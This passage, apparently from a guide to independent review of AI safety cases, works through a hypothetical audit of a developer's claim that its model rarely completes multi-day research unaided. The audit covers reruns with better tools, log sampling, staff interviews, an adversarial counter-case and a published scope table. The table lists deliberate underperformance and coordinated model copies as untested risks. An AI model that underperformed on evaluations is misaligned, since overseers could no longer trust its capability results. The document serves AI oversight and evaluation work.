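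Investigators should secure the right to these records in writing before they start. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities during METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had not yet reached a conclusion from the check. Anthropic regards information about computing power as commercially sensitive, but a list of jobs that opened one task suite would reveal much less than the company's whole computing budget would.

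The invented developer hands over the output of the second run, in which the model had better tools and finished one of the 12 long tasks. This doesn't refute the claim, since a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would finish at least one task in 46% of such runs. But it shows that the tools may matter and that the investigators need more data.

### Rerunning the tests and talking to staff

The investigators first repeat a few of the reported tests exactly. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating tests can reveal errors in the original setup, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. The investigators need full instructions for the tests and nearly the same version of the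 model, and some results will still differ because the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

An exact repeat would use the same weak tools, so the investigators spend two weeks improving them, then give the model five attempts at each of the 12 long tasks. They choose a total of 60 attempts because supporting "fewer than one in 20" with 95% confidence requires at least 59 attempts, all of them failures. The exact repeats resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, while the attempts with better tools are closer to a red team's work and can show that the original tests underestimated the model.

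The model succeeds in four of the 60 attempts, or about 7%, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 15%. The true bound is probably higher because attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. The claim might still be true, but the tests don't establish it.

Interviews come next, with a neutral investigator asking the questions, as in a continental court. METR held about 15 in its autumn assessment. If the invented developer has 300 research staff and the investigators pick 15 at random, they have a 23% chance of interviewing any of the five engineers who know about the second run. It is better to use the job index, which lists the account that started the run. The investigators should talk to the engineer whose account it is before they ask the company for the output, so that nobody has time to prepare an answer.

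The auditors choose some interviewees at random, because the index omits anything that wasn't recorded. It is useful to ask everyone which result they expected to see in the safety case but didn't. The interviews can reveal unrecorded tests and differences between what staff believe and what the safety case reports. They work badly if staff fear the consequences of talking, so auditors should not treat cautious, identical answers as confirmation of the safety case.

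### The counter-case and the decision

The two opponents get everything the investigators collected and may ask for more. Their role, which comes from adversarial procedure, is mainly to catch conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. They argue that a model with a 15% success rate would fail all 12 tasks about one time in seven, so the original run was weak evidence even if nothing was wrong with it. The logs contain only 11 relevant projects, and the staff in the survey had used the same weak tools.

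The developer replies that all four successes came from two tasks whose results a computer can check automatically. The model could keep trying until it passed the check, and most real research has no such check. This is a good reply, and the investigators might have missed the point if the developer had no chance to respond. The decider asks the investigators how common such tasks are in the company's work. They go back to the register and estimate that such tasks make up about a third of the work.

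The decider then makes a separate finding on each of the three questions:

- The reported scores are accurate.
- The record was incomplete until the investigators found the second run.
- The evidence doesn't show that the model completes fewer than one in 20 projects.

The claim fails even though nobody has proved it false, because the developer has the burden of proof. The board can keep the stronger precautions, or the developer can return with new tests that support a narrower claim about research that a computer can't check automatically.

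A separate decider can notice when an investigator is too attached to an early explanation or an opponent is exaggerating. The decider can also refuse an untested compromise, such as letting the model work unattended for two days instead of three.

### Publishing what nobody checked

The published report lists what the reviewers did and didn't check. This list serves as the auditor's statement of scope and gives outsiders something they can judge, as the sceptics demand. It can keep readers from trusting the review too much, though it can't correct a defect in the safety case.

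| Point | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| Scores in the reported run | Checked against all 12 transcripts |
| Other runs of the suite | Checked against the job index; staff computers and contractors not covered |
| Projects the model finished alone | 300 random logs read; only 11 were multi-day projects |
| Several copies working together | Not tested |
| Deliberate underperformance | Not tested |
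| Tools due in the next six months | Developer's description only |

The reviewers should also publish how much their results depend on their own choices. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR also gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that came from other ways of analysing the data. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

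The developer may still redact the report, but the reviewers need the right to say so, as METR had in its autumn assessment.

### The cost, and what to cut

The work might take roughly 30 person-weeks over 12 weeks if the developer cooperates, but could easily take twice that if its records are badly kept.

| Step | Who | Person-weeks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the decision | Investigators | 1 | Week 1 |
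| List the ways it could be false | Investigators | 2 | Week 1 |
| Trace the evidence to raw records | Investigators | 4 | Weeks 2–4 |
| Test completeness | Investigators | 5 | Weeks 2–4 |
| Rerun tests with the same and better tools | Investigators | 6 | Weeks 5–7 |
| Interview staff | Investigators | 3 | Weeks 5–7 |
| Write the counter-case and hear the reply | Opponents | 6 | Weeks 8–10 |
| Decide | Decider | 1 | Week 11 |
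| Publish | Two investigators | 2 | Week 12 |

METR's autumn assessment was about the same size, taking the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks. A team that already works inside the company could save time at the start. CNA reports that six METR employees had equipment, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic by mid-October. They could do the investigators' job, but the opponents should come from somewhere else.

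Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews take longer when information is scattered across teams, and suggest that the company appoint one person to coordinate. The coordinator would help with documents but shouldn't attend interviews or know in advance which logs the investigators will sample.

If the board has to decide in four weeks, the investigators should first drop any attempt to give each piece of evidence a numerical weight. The two members of Barrett and colleagues' team who tried this found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The investigators can next drop exact repeats of the reported tests, because the attempts with better tools reveal more about the claim. They can also cut the log sample from 300 to 100, which raises the upper bound for the supplied logs from 1% to 3%.

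The formal counter-case is harder to give up, but one opponent could instead spend a week on the two or three most serious objections. This would save five person-weeks and keep the developer's right of reply.

The independent list and the comparison with the job index should stay. The list takes only a few days, and the index is the investigators' best chance of finding the second run. If the developer won't provide an index, the reviewers can still comment on the evidence they saw, but they should tell the board before the release date that they have no opinion on whether it was complete.
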